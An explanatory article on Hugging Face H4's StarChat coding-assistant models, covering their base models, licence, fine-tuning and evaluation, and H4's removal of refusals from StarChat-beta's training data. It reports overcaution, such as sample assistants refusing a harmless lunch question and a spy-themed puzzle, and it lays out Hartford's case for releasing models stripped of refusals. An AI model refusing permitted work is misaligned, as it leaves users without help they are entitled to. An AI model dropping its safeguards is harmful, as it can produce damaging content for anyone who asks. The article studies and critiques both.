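# StarChat: the coding assistant models of Hugging Face H4 and BigCode

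## The StarChat models, their makers and the models they were built on

StarChat is a series of three language models that answer programming questions in conversation. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models, released StarChat-alpha in May 2023, StarChat-beta in June 2023 and StarChat2 in March 2024. All three are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their weights, the billions of numerical parameters set during training, and run or alter the models on their own hardware. Hugging Face's H4 team made each one by taking a code-completion model from BigCode, an open research collaboration, and training it further on example conversations until it answered questions as an assistant would.

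A model card is the page where a model's makers describe its training, uses and limits. The sample question on Hugging Face's *Model Card for StarChat Alpha* is how to sort a list in Python. The sample answer gives the `sort()` method, three lines of example code and an explanation that the method sorts the list in place. H4 warned on this card, and on Hugging Face's *Model Card for StarChat-β* and *Model Card for StarChat2 15B*, that the models' code may look valid but fail to compile or give wrong results, that it may contain security holes, and that the models tend to produce false web addresses.

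BigCode released StarCoder, the base model for StarChat-alpha, on 4 May 2023, according to Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Name of the Stack v2*. It announced StarChat-alpha on 9 May in the news list of its code repository, a copy of which is on Hugging Face. The best evidence for StarChat-beta's release date is the upload history in Hugging Face's *starchat-beta* (2023), which shows that H4 uploaded the model on 7 June 2023 and edited its card over the next two days. The news list on Ecosyste.ms' *The Alignment Handbook* page dates StarChat2 to 12 March 2024, and H4 opened the repository for an intermediate version, Hugging Face's *starchat2-15b-sft-v0.1*, on the same day. H4 wrote a blog post about StarChat-alpha but no post or paper about StarChat-beta, so the StarChat-beta card is the main record of how and why H4 made it.

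### H4 and BigCode

H4's name stands for "helpful, honest, harmless, and huggy", which is how the team aims to make language models, according to its Hugging Face page. The first three are a common summary of what an assistant should be. H4 calls this work alignment, meaning training that brings a model's behaviour closer to what people want from it. Much of the team's output consists of recipes, the datasets, scripts and settings that let others repeat the training. It collects them in the Alignment Handbook, which includes the recipe for StarChat2. H4 says on the handbook's PyPI page that it created the handbook because practitioners had few public resources on how to train models towards people's preferences, what data to collect and what to measure.

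BigCode is a much larger and looser group. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow set it up in September 2022 to develop code models openly and responsibly, and by early 2024 it had brought together more than 1,100 people from universities and companies, as Lozhkov and colleagues report. Its first major product was The Stack, 6.4 terabytes of source code in 384 programming languages, all from repositories whose licences permit wide reuse. Programmers could check whether The Stack contained their code and ask BigCode to remove it. Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) report in *StarCoder* that only 44 people had asked for removal when BigCode prepared that model's training data. They describe this effort as taking place amid lawsuits over GitHub Copilot, the best-known commercial coding assistant, and at a time when companies were releasing models without their training data.

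BigCode and H4 divided the work on StarChat fairly clearly. BigCode gathered the code and trained the base models. H4 chose the conversations, trained the models further on them and wrote the model cards. The two groups overlapped, however. Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face is a corresponding author of the StarCoder paper and co-wrote the StarChat-alpha blog post with eight others. BigCode's repository holds the training code for StarChat-alpha, and BigCode lists StarChat among its tools and demos. But H4 decided how the assistant should answer, including what to do about requests it might decline.

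### From completing code to answering requests

A base model is a language model that has learned only to continue text or code. It estimates which token is likely to come next, where a token is a piece of text a few characters long. It then adds a token to the text and repeats the process. StarCoder's makers trained it mostly on files from GitHub, so it produces text that would plausibly come next in such a file.

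On the page for *StarCoderBase*, the base model of StarChat-alpha, BigCode's developers warn that commands like "Write a function that computes the square root." do not work well. The model continues text, and in a file on GitHub that sentence might be the first item in a list of exercises, where the most likely next line is the second exercise. It might also be a comment above a gap that a student is supposed to fill. The model may still write the function, but nothing in its training marks the sentence as a request. If the user types `def square_root(x):` instead, the natural continuation is the body of the function, which is the kind of text the model was trained to produce.

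BigCode saw a version of this problem in its own tests. In slides from August 2023, Li (2023), first author on the StarCoder paper, reported that the model commonly failed by writing the comment "# solution here" instead of a solution. The remedy was to present the test question as a file named `solutions_1.py` in a folder of solutions, with a comment announcing the correct implementation, so that working code became the likely continuation. This helped StarCoder, but Li saw no similar gain for the closely related StarCoderBase, so careful wording is an unreliable substitute for a model that follows requests.

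BigCode also offered a more general workaround, the Tech Assistant prompt, which is text placed before the user's question to make the model act as a technical assistant. Hugging Face's public chat site used a similar method for a time. According to a reply in the Hugging Face discussion thread *Question about Fine-Tuning Model for Dialogue*, the StarCoderBase on that site had been given a series of dialogues as a prompt, whereas StarChat was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while a prompt leaves them unchanged and its examples take up room in every conversation.

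H4 did this through supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a base model on example conversations so that it imitates the assistant's answers. Only the training material differs from before. The model still predicts the next token, and the training program still adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the example answer more probable. After training on enough conversations in which a useful reply follows a question, the model predicts a useful reply after a question. StarChat-alpha and StarChat-beta were both trained in part on the OpenAssistant dataset, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated.

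A model learns to imitate the manner of the answers it trains on as well as their content. Some example conversations contain refusals, where the assistant declines a user's request, and a model that trains on enough of them will learn to refuse too. The makers of a dataset therefore shape much of an assistant's behavior before training starts. For StarChat-beta, H4 filtered the refusals out of the training data.

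Many commercial assistants are also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which steers a model towards answers that people rated higher. Usually, people compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the assistant is trained to score well with that second model. RLHF can teach a model which of two passable answers is better, which a single example answer does not show. *OpenAssistant Conversations*, which covers both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, introduced a public dataset of the same name because good human feedback is expensive and companies often keep it private. H4 did not report using RLHF on any of the StarChat models, and warned that they could produce problematic text, especially when a user asks for it. StarChat2 was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), a cheaper method that learns from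 pairs of better and worse answers.

### The four base models

The names in the StarCoder family are easy to confuse, and the makers themselves used them loosely. On 9 May 2023, BigCode announced that it had fine-tuned "StarCoder" as an assistant, but StarChat-alpha was built on StarCoderBase, as H4 specifies further down the model card. No StarChat model was built on the model named simply StarCoder.

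| Base model | Training | Context | StarChat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase | 1 trillion tokens, over 80 programming languages | 8K tokens | StarChat-alpha |
| StarCoder | StarCoderBase plus 35 billion tokens of Python | 8K tokens | none |
| StarCoderPlus | StarCoderBase plus English web text | 8K tokens | StarChat-beta |
| StarCoder2-15B | over 4 trillion tokens, over 600 programming languages | 16K tokens | StarChat2 |

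StarCoderBase has 15.5 billion parameters. Its training data contained about 250 billion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's transparency report *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), so a trillion tokens of training amounts to roughly four passes over the data. Most of the data was code, but it also included 54 gigabytes of GitHub issues, the threads in which programmers report and discuss bugs, so the model had been trained on discussions of code before H4 trained it on conversations. The context in the table is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In a chat, the earlier questions and answers and the new reply all have to fit within it.

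BigCode gave StarCoderPlus extra training on English, whereas StarCoder had received extra training on Python. This makes StarCoderPlus seem a sensible base for an assistant that has to understand questions and explain itself, though H4 did not explain the choice on the StarChat-beta card. The first two StarChat models differ in both their base model and their training conversations, so a gap between their scores cannot by itself show which difference caused it.

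BigCode trained StarCoder2-15B on a second version of The Stack, built from the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that preserves source code. The new training set was four times the size of the first. The first Stack held only code under permissive licences, but the second also included files with no licence, as Lozhkov and colleagues explain. BigCode also trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on this data, and Real Python notes that only the 15-billion-parameter model covers all of the 600-plus languages. On the page for BigCode's *StarCoder2*, the developers repeat the warning about the square-root request and state that this is "not an instruction model".

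BigCode and H4 both compared code models using HumanEval, a test of 164 Python problems from OpenAI. Each problem consists of the opening of a function and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a program runs the result against test cases. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt. Testers often generate several answers per problem to make the score less variable. If *c* of *n* answers pass, the problem contributes *c*/*n*, and pass@1 is the average over all 164 problems.

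BigCode's *StarCoder* page lists a HumanEval pass@1 of 40.8%, or about 67 problems, and the developers report 46.3%, or about 76 problems, for StarCoder2-15B. These scores are only roughly comparable at best, because BigCode says the StarCoder score came from a special prompt but doesn't say this of the StarCoder2 score. HumanEval also suits base models unusually well, because they learned to finish half-written functions. A high score is good evidence that a model can write short Python functions, but much weaker evidence that it will understand a question or explain its code, which are the abilities H4 set out to add.

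### The OpenRAIL-M licence

BigCode released its models under the BigCode OpenRAIL-M licence, a version of the Open Responsible AI Model licence. It lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models without paying royalties, including for commercial purposes, but users must agree not to use them for certain purposes, such as generating malware. Li and colleagues wrote that they had revised an earlier form of the licence to make it more practical for companies and to encourage the sharing of documentation such as model cards. To download StarCoder, users first had to log in to Hugging Face and accept the agreement. The licence does not meet the usual definition of open source, which rules out restrictions on how people use the software, so the models are more accurately called "open-weight".

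A StarCoder2 model can reproduce passages of its training data word for word. The original author's licence, which is separate from the model's, may then require attribution. BigCode provides a search index so that users can check where a passage came from.

H4 released StarChat-beta and StarChat2 under the same licence, which allows companies to build either model into a product. On the StarChat-beta card, H4 advised people to use the model only for education and research because it was likely to generate problematic text on request, though the general terms of the licence do not limit use to research. The StarChat2 card does not include this advice.

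## How StarChat-alpha was trained to hold a conversation

H4's launch post, *Creating a Coding Assistant with StarCoder*, describes how it made StarChat-alpha. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reproduced the post's code, examples and figures on 14 May 2023 in *秒杀自动编码Copilot!「动嘴编程」神器StarChat开源,码农狂喜*. H4 began with a long prompt in front of every question, which needs no training.

### The Tech Assistant prompt

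The AI company Anthropic had already written a prompt of this kind. It opens with a paragraph about a helpful, polite and honest assistant, continues with sample dialogues, and ends with the user's question and the word "Assistant:". The model's most likely continuation is an answer in the style of the samples. The program then adds that answer and the user's next question to the prompt and gives the model the whole text again.

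BigCode's developers tried Anthropic's prompt on StarCoder and got what Li and colleagues call a "somewhat capable yet brittle technical assistant". They made the Tech Assistant prompt by adding programming dialogues, some from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange and some of their own. In these dialogues the assistant writes and tests functions, fixes a faulty factorial program, translates a line of Python into Java and helps a user whose Python cannot find an installed library. The prompt's opening paragraph describes an assistant that "doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful", but in one dialogue the assistant declines to say whether it would rather have a pizza or a burger for lunch, replying that it only gives technical support. It declines again when the user says that going further is fine, then agrees to write a program that picks one at random.

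A model that imitates sample answers can pick up their faults. In one dialogue, the assistant writes a function that merges two lists, then three test cases, one with two empty lists. It then rewrites the function to handle lists of unequal length, but the new version crashes on the empty lists because it relies on a counter that Python never sets when there is nothing to loop over. Li and colleagues warn that the prompted assistant sometimes proposes wrong solutions, gets facts wrong and makes offensive comments.

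H4 considered cost the main drawback of using Anthropic's prompt. The prompt runs to as many as 6,000 tokens, nearly three quarters of StarCoder's context, and the model has to process them again at every turn. Fine-tuning replaces this repeated processing with a single training run. H4's training conversations open with one sentence introducing a dialogue between a human and an AI assistant called StarChat. The usage example on the Hugging Face model card omits that sentence.

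### The OpenAssistant conversations

H4 named two public collections that could teach a base model to converse. ShareGPT held about 90,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. H4 chose the other, the OpenAssistant dataset, for which more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of the conversation. *OpenAssistant Conversations* reports that the full collection has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, and that a machine generated 8,576 of the messages.

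The project split the work into small tasks. One volunteer wrote an opening prompt, and others checked it for spam and rated its quality. Volunteers then replied as either the assistant or the user, and ranked alternative assistant replies to the same message. Since a message can have several replies, each conversation forms a tree. The sample tree on the OpenAssistant dataset page starts with a question about why we can't divide by zero. It has two alternative answers, one of which is followed by a remark that math is confusing and then an explanation of irrational numbers. The path from the opening prompt to any message is an ordinary conversation. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 contain only an opening prompt. The files the project suggests for fine-tuning contain 10,364 finished trees with 88,838 messages. StarChat-alpha used this first release, and LAION, the non-profit organisation that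 hosted the project, later published a final version called oasst2.

Under the project's guidelines, volunteers were supposed to write assistant replies that were polite, concise, friendly and mindful of safety. They were to turn down requests for illegal or highly inappropriate content, but not to reject whole categories of requests. They were also to point out dangers and the weaknesses of automated assistants. The project's own test models followed these guidelines closely, so StarChat-alpha probably learned some of the same caution.

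The volunteers were unrepresentative of the public. In a survey on the project's Discord server, about 89% of respondents identified as male and the median age was 26, though the survey drew only 270 answers, presumably from the keener participants. A small number of very active people also wrote a large share of the messages, so their idea of a good answer strongly influences any model trained on the data.

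H4 split the trees into separate dialogues, so several dialogues can share the same opening. It kept only the English ones to avoid straying too far from the data BigCode had used to train StarCoder. This left 19,034 dialogues for training and 2,115 for testing.

The first of these dialogues is a debate about whether a society could exist without law, a topic unrelated to the coding assistant H4 was building. OpenAssistant's own models, which the project trained from general-purpose base models, solved between 9% and 20% of the HumanEval problems, while ChatGPT solved 72%. StarCoderBase could learn from the dataset how a conversation goes, but it had to have the programming skill already.

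H4 suggested that StarCoder readily learned to hold a conversation because its training data included GitHub issues, which contain a lot of ordinary English. An example from Li and colleagues fits this explanation. When they gave StarCoder the start of an issue about a program that had run out of graphics memory, the model wrote a second user's reply with sensible advice on freeing memory.

The launch post covers only the OpenAssistant data, but H4's model card also lists databricks-dolly-15k, a collection of about 15,000 instructions and answers from the software company Databricks. A BigCode developer named the same two datasets in a Hugging Face discussion. The model card is the better guide to the training data because it describes the model that people can download. Someone who follows the launch post step by step will end up with a somewhat different model. H4 did not say in what proportions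 it mixed the two datasets.

### Marking the turns

Before training, H4 had to turn each dialogue into a single string of tokens. The simplest way is to write "Human:" or "Assistant:" before each message and put one end marker after the whole dialogue. H4 rejected this format because a model trained on it does not stop after its answer. Another "Human:" line usually followed each answer in the training data, so the model writes the user's next question, answers it, and continues until it produces the end marker. Developers then need extra code to remove the surplus text.

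H4 instead adapted ChatML, a format that OpenAI had released with ChatGPT's programming interface in early March 2023 (Rickard, 2023, *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*). ChatML puts a start marker and the speaker's role before each message and an end marker after it, as Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* explains. H4 used separate markers for the user, the assistant, and the system message, which is the text at the top that sets out the assistant's character. A fourth marker ends every turn. H4 added all four to StarCoder's vocabulary so that each would be a single token. The base model had never seen these tokens, so it had to learn their meaning during fine-tuning.

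### Learning only the assistant's part

H4 demonstrated the training method on a short exchange. The user asks, "Hello, can you help me?" and the assistant replies, "Sure, what can I do for you?" The exchange is 25 tokens long, including markers and line breaks. The training program copies the 25 token numbers into a list of labels, which are the correct answers for the model's predictions. It then replaces every label from the user marker up to the assistant marker with −100, which the loss function ignores. This masks 11 tokens and leaves 14 unmasked.

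The loss is the number that training tries to make smaller. In supervised fine-tuning it is the negative log-likelihood of the target text, as Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* explains. For this exchange, averaged over the tokens that count, it is

*L* = −(1/14) Σ ln *p*(token | all the tokens before it)

where the sum runs over the 14 unmasked tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct one. If the model gives the first token of "Sure" a probability of 2%, that token adds about 3.9 to the sum. At 50% it adds only 0.7. The user's words are still among "all the tokens before", so the model learns to answer in the light of them. But it pays no penalty for failing to predict them, which makes sense, because in real use a person will supply the question. In 2023 H4 wrote its own function for this masking. The current version of Hugging Face's training library has a setting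 for it, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes.

Of the 14 remaining tokens, 10 belong to the assistant's sentence, and the others are the assistant marker, the end-of-turn marker and two line breaks. H4's function also leaves the system message unmasked, which can't matter much because the message is the same in every dialogue. The end-of-turn marker matters most, because including it in the loss raises its probability at the point where the answer is complete. When StarChat-alpha is running, the program around it stops generation as soon as this token, number 49155, appears.

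Masking alone would not have stopped the runaway dialogue, because the program would keep generating text without a signal to stop. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a model may extend the user's message instead of replying if a developer leaves out the tokens that open the assistant's turn, and the wrong markers make a model perform drastically worse. Anyone who runs StarChat-alpha therefore has to reproduce H4's format exactly.

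### Six chip-hours of training

StarCoderBase's weights take up roughly 60 gigabytes of memory at full precision. Training needs much more, because the program must also store a gradient and optimizer states for each weight. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the weight, and the optimizer states are running records of past gradients that help set the size of the change. A single A100, the Nvidia chip that H4 used, has only 80 gigabytes of memory.

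H4 got around this with DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which splits the weights, gradients and optimizer states across several chips so that none of them has to store everything. Training took about 45 minutes on eight A100s, or about six chip-hours. H4 also mentioned LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones.

H4 published its training code. *Safurai 001* (2023) describes another coding assistant, whose developers used H4's code and dialogue format to train StarCoder on about 200,000 examples of their own. The training took ten hours on the same type of chip.

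### OpenAI's models as judges

H4 demonstrated StarChat-alpha with three plotting tasks: a pair of bar charts, a map with Germany and Spain in red, and a scatter plot of basketball statistics. It acknowledged choosing examples in which the code ran. However, the bar-chart code in Xinzhiyuan's copy calls the plotting library Seaborn without importing it, so it fails unless the user has already imported Seaborn.

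To test the models more systematically, H4 ran the base and fine-tuned versions on four standard benchmarks: school science questions, common-sense reasoning, multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and a test of whether a model can tell facts from tempting falsehoods. The fine-tuned model did better, but H4 did not think the gains reflected its ability to converse. H4 called human ranking the gold standard for evaluating that ability, but as a quick experiment it used AI judges, as the makers of the chatbot Vicuna had done.

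ChatGPT helped to write the 115 test questions, which were mostly about Python. Three quarters asked for code and the rest for feedback on buggy code. An OpenAI model then scored the answers from 1 to 8, and the fine-tuned model beat its base in 95.6% of cases, or about 110 of the 115. That margin is far too large to be luck, but its significance depends on how reliable the scoring model is and how strong the base model is.

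H4 published one case in full, with verdicts from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. The task was to write a Python function that reverses a string. The fine-tuned model wrote a working function that puts each character at the front of a list and then joins the list together. The base model never produced a working function. It set a few of the function's properties, wrote out the markers for a new user turn, invented a line for the user ("Here is my attempt:") and rambled about variables. GPT-4 gave the base model 4 and the fine-tuned model 7, while ChatGPT gave the base model 8 and the fine-tuned model 7.

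ChatGPT's scores are clearly wrong, but its comments are mostly right. It pointed out that the base model's code does not reverse the string, described the fine-tuned model's function correctly and called it "more accurate, efficient, and readable". It also credited the base model with keeping up with recent Python features, but the line it cited is a syntax error. GPT-4's scores are sensible, but it praised the fine-tuned model for its "slicing method", and the function does no slicing. Both judges wrote their scores before their comments, so neither could base the scores on the comments.

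In this case, the choice of judge decides which model wins. H4 did not make clear which judge produced the 95.6%, though it observed that ChatGPT tended to give scores in the middle of the scale while GPT-4 was more likely to give a 1 or an 8. It concluded that AI judges provide a valuable signal but that researchers had much to learn about calibrating them against people. For the questions that asked for code, running the answers was also a simpler check.

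The untuned base model was a weak opponent. OpenAssistant's makers left base models out of their own comparisons on HumanEval and two tests of chat ability, calling such benchmarks "unsuitable" for models without instruction training. A win over an untuned base is good evidence that the fine-tuning worked, meaning that the model now answers the question and then stops. It is little evidence that the model writes better code than before, because a base model can fail by misreading the task. StarCoder's HumanEval score, for instance, drops from 40.8% to 33.6% without BigCode's file-name prompt. The result also doesn't show how StarChat-alpha compared with other assistants.

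StarCoderBase with the Tech Assistant prompt would have been a fairer baseline. H4 did not report that comparison, so its figures don't show whether fine-tuning gave better answers than the long prompt or only reduced the compute needed for each answer.

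## Why refusals were removed from StarChat-beta's training data

Hugging Face's H4 team removed refusals from the conversations it used to train StarChat-beta, along with answers that lecture the user or add ethical warnings, whether or not those answers also do the task. On the model card, H4 calls the resulting dataset "uncensored". It says it made the change because removing the "in-built alignment" had raised the model's scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, and made the model more helpful at coding tasks.

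H4 started from openassistant-guanaco, a subset of the OpenAssistant dataset with only the highest-rated path through each conversation tree. It filtered this subset with the recipe used on "the ShareGPT datasets behind the WizardLM". WizardLM is a chat model trained on data from ChatGPT, and the developer Eric Hartford had released versions of it trained without refusals. H4's description is slightly muddled, because the ShareGPT conversations were Vicuna's training data, and Hartford had adapted his method from earlier work on Vicuna.

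H4 never fully explained why it filtered out refusals, but the model card and the WizardLM precedent suggest an argument. A model learns to refuse from the refusals in its training data, and refusing makes a coding assistant less useful. On this argument, removing those examples improves the model, and anyone who needs safeguards can add them later. Each step is open to dispute, and H4 published very little evidence that the filtering improved performance.

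### What "in-built alignment" covers

H4 used "in-built alignment" to mean the refusals and moralising answers already in the dataset. This is narrower than H4's usual sense of "alignment", which also covers the dataset's helpful answers, which H4 kept.

Filtering a dataset is also different from leaving out RLHF, which comes after a model has learned to converse. H4 did not use RLHF on StarChat-beta, and it did not add a filter to check the model's replies like the one OpenAI uses with ChatGPT. *OpenAssistant Conversations* mentions this kind of safeguard as a possible addition to models trained on its data, for example a second model that blocks or rewrites unsuitable requests.

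BigCode's *StarCoderPlus* page warns that the base model itself can carry stereotypes common online. Filtering the conversations does not remove these, because they are in the weights before H4's training begins. After H4 removed the refusals, no other step in its process was designed to teach StarChat-beta to decline harmful requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

Hartford explains in *Uncensored Models* that a model learns to refuse from the refusals in its training data, including when to refuse and how to word the refusal.

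His example from the WizardLM data is a puzzle about a spy who wants to hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letters of some quotations about success. The assistant declines, saying it cannot help with illegal or unethical activities, including espionage. A useful answer would have pointed out that the message has thirteen letters but the user supplied only five quotations. A model trained on this exchange learns to refuse when it sees the word "spy" instead of addressing the problem with the puzzle.

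H4 later saw the same kind of imitation in its own work. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a general chat model that the team trained on 1.47 million conversations generated by a version of ChatGPT. The model began answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, so H4 filtered the data. This is good evidence that models repeat stock phrases from their training data in answers where they make no sense.

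Hartford, however, was writing about data generated by ChatGPT, whereas people wrote nearly all of the OpenAssistant dataset. He objected that OpenAI's undisclosed decisions were passing into open models "like a big brother teaching little brother". The OpenAssistant project published its rules for volunteers, which drew on the idea of informed consent. A model learns to imitate refusals in the same way whoever wrote them, but the complaint about inheriting one company's values mostly doesn't apply to OpenAssistant.

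H4 did not report how many conversations it removed, but a parallel project gives a rough idea. *OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) filtered moralising answers out of the same Guanaco selection and kept 8,587 samples. The selection has one path per tree, and the OpenAssistant release has 10,364 finished trees, so the filter removed at most about one sample in six. The paper also thanks Lewis Tunstall, the first author of the StarChat-alpha post, for help with this data, so its version may be close to H4's.

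### What refusals cost a programmer

Refusing by reflex is a particular problem for a coding assistant, because it leads the assistant to reject legitimate requests that contain alarming words. Programmers kill child processes, for example, and write scripts that attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

H4 gave no example of StarChat-alpha doing this. Muennighoff and colleagues counted code in only about 2.5% of the samples they kept, though they say this count is probably too low. Most of the refusals that H4 removed were therefore probably about other subjects, and would have harmed a coding assistant only if the habit of refusing spread to code. The car-cleaning question shows that a habit can spread, but the training set in that case was more than a hundred times larger and came from a different source.

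The filter can also remove advice that a programmer would want. If the assistant writes a login page that stores passwords unsafely, a good answer includes a warning about it. H4 warns that StarChat-beta may write code with security holes. Telling a lecture from useful advice takes judgement, and the descriptions of these filters are loose. Muennighoff and colleagues say in the body of their paper that they removed "moralizing" answers, but in an appendix they say that they removed answers that refuse to comply. Refusals are fairly easy to spot, but Hartford also set out to delete "biased" answers, and one reader of his post objected that this may replace one bias with another.

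### Hartford's case for composable alignment

Hartford objects to a single alignment for everyone, not to alignment in general. He calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and adds that this protects the companies behind them. But he describes ChatGPT's alignment as following American popular culture and law, with a liberal and progressive slant, and argues that Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other group deserve a model of their own.

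His remedy is "composable alignment". Developers would first train a model that follows instructions but has no alignment built in, and each group would then add whatever alignment it wanted. He thinks the unaligned model has to come first because otherwise there is nothing to build on. QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* page says the filtered model was made for this purpose and suggests RLHF with LoRA as one way to add alignment.

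Hartford also defends uses that an aligned model may block, such as writing a novel with murderous characters or asking about bombs out of curiosity. He argues from ownership too: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares the model to a toaster, a car and a knife, and holds users responsible for what they do with its output.

The weakness of composability is that someone has to add the second layer. Hartford does not test whether safeguards added later work as well as examples mixed into the original training. His claim that the model must start out unaligned is also doubtful, since a group could fine-tune an aligned model towards its own values without first removing its alignment. His work shows that people who dislike a model's refusals can filter the data and retrain, provided the data is public. H4 could have released a version of StarChat-beta that sometimes refused,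 and users who wanted one that didn't could still have made it. The dispute is therefore largely about the default, which matters because most people use a model without changing it.

H4 said it removed the refusals to improve performance, and it did not repeat Hartford's political or ownership arguments. In practice, however, it did what he recommended by releasing the model without the refusals and leaving any safeguards to others.

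### A warning and a permissive licence

H4 acknowledged the drawback of removing refusals, warning that StarChat-beta "is likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so". It advised using the model only for education and research, but the licence does not require this, so a company could sell a product built on StarChat-beta without breaching the licence.

Other researchers judged StarChat-beta by its licence. Muennighoff and colleagues classed it as "permissive", meaning that its weights were freely available and could be used commercially. They put models trained on OpenAI's outputs in a separate category, because OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to develop competing models. StarChat-beta's human-written data, which made Hartford's complaint less relevant, therefore also made the model more attractive to businesses, though H4's advice would exclude them.

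The comparison with a knife also fails once a developer puts the model in a product. The product's users may never see the model card, and Hartford himself favours alignment for public services of this kind. H4 also ran a public demo of StarChat-beta.

### The leaderboard claim

Training StarCoderPlus twice with the same settings, once on the filtered conversations and once on the originals, and comparing the results would test H4's claim directly. H4 may have done this, since "we found" implies some comparison, but the card has no figures for it. A user asked for the experiment scripts in a discussion on the model's page (ocramz, in *"Uncensoring" vs gen quality*), and the thread shows no reply.

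H4 was well placed to run such a test. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the StarChat-alpha post, recalls in Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* that the leaderboard began as an internal evaluation tool. According to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, it displayed four tests in its early months. clefourrier (2023), in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, lists them as ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing what plausibly happens next), MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) and TruthfulQA (resisting common falsehoods). All four are multiple-choice and none tests code, so H4 must have based its remark about coding on something else, which it did not describe.

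The claim is also harder to explain because these four tests are multiple-choice. The testing program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of having it write an answer, so the model cannot lose marks by refusing. Removing refusals could still raise scores indirectly, for instance if training on them had slightly degraded the base model's knowledge. But such a gain would be little evidence of whether users get more help.

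The published scores can at least show how much the change of base model matters. An automated account, leaderboard-pr-bot, posted the results for StarChat-beta and StarChat-alpha in separate posts, both titled *Adding Evaluation Results*. BigCode lists its own results for StarCoderPlus.

| Test (% score) | StarChat-alpha | StarCoderPlus | StarChat-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 31.6 | 48.9 | 52.5 |
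| HellaSwag | 49.4 | 77.3 | 80.6 |
| MMLU | 30.8 | 45.1 | 42.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.7 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Mean of the four | 38.9 | 52.3 | 55.8 |

StarChat-beta scores about 17 points higher than StarChat-alpha on average, but most of that gap comes from its base model. StarCoderPlus (middle column) was already 13 points ahead of StarChat-alpha before H4 trained it on any conversations, most likely because of its extra English. H4's fine-tuning added about 3.5 points, with a large gain on TruthfulQA and a small loss on MMLU. Those 3.5 points are the effect of the whole fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the filter helped, hurt or had no effect.

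### Tests on code

Muennighoff and colleagues tested StarChat-beta's coding ability with an extended version of HumanEval. It covers six programming languages and adds explaining and repairing code to the original task of writing a function. They compared StarChat-beta with StarCoder, not with its own base model.

On writing code, StarChat-beta had an average pass@1 of 26.3% and StarCoder 27.6%. For Python alone, the scores were almost identical, at 33.5% and 33.6%. A fairer comparison is with StarCoderPlus, the model H4 fine-tuned, for which BigCode reports a Python score of 26.7%. By that comparison, fine-tuning raised the Python score by about 7 points, or 11 of the 164 problems, though the two teams used different prompts.

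In the explanation task, a model describes a working function in words, then has to rebuild the function from that description alone. StarChat-beta averaged 20.1%, while StarCoder scored zero because it answered the request for an explanation with more code. StarCoder averaged 16.6% when the testers instead gave it a file with a gap where the function's description belonged. So StarCoder could describe code moderately well, and StarChat-beta's main advantage was that users could ask it for an explanation directly. StarChat-beta often wrote explanations so long that the test cut them off.

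StarChat-beta's printed average for repair is 11.2%, but the scores in that row average 15.0%, compared with 13.4% for StarCoder.

| Repairing code, pass@1 (%) | StarChat-beta | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 18.1 | 8.7 |
| JavaScript | 18.1 | 15.7 |
| Java | 24.1 | 13.3 |
| Go | 18.1 | 20.1 |
| C++ | 8.2 | 15.6 |
| Rust | 3.6 | 6.7 |

StarChat-beta was better in three languages and worse in the other three. StarCoder averaged 30.5%, twice StarChat-beta's score, when the request was formatted like the records of code changes in StarCoder's training data.

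None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the filter. *OctoPack* comes closest in a separate experiment, where Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned StarCoder only on their filtered OpenAssistant data. Its score for writing Python code rose from 33.6% to 46.4%, so conversations without refusals can make a good coding assistant. But the score rose almost as much, to 43.0%, when they instead used about 5,000 exercises that StarCoder had generated itself. Most of the improvement seems to come from learning to follow instructions, which many datasets can teach. The researchers did not train a model on the unfiltered conversations, so the value of removing refusals remains unknown.

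### Six passes over a small dataset

According to the card's training record, H4 went through the data six times in a total of 90 steps of 256 sequences each, or about 3,900 sequences per pass. After each pass, it measured the loss on conversations held out of training.

This validation loss was lowest after the second pass, at 1.262, and then rose to 1.472 by the sixth. Meanwhile, the loss on the training conversations fell from 1.53 to 0.57. The geometric mean probability the model gave the correct next token dropped from 28% to 23% on unseen conversations, but reached 57% on the ones it had trained on. The model was overfitting, increasingly memorising its examples. If H4 released the final version, as developers usually do, that version had a higher validation loss than the one from four passes earlier.

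A rising validation loss does not always mean worse answers. Tunstall and colleagues found that Zephyr kept improving on chat tests after it had clearly overfitted during DPO. But they also found that more than one pass of supervised fine-tuning before DPO made long DPO training harmful. If StarChat-beta behaves the same way, its six passes of fine-tuning made it a poor starting point for adding alignment later.

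### The same claim for Zephyr

In October 2023 H4 made nearly the same claim about Zephyr-7B-beta, the chat model that came out of the car-cleaning episode. According to Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta* card, removing the datasets' in-built alignment improved results on MT-Bench and made the model more helpful. The claim is more plausible for Zephyr because in MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates written replies to open questions, so a pointless disclaimer can lower the score directly.

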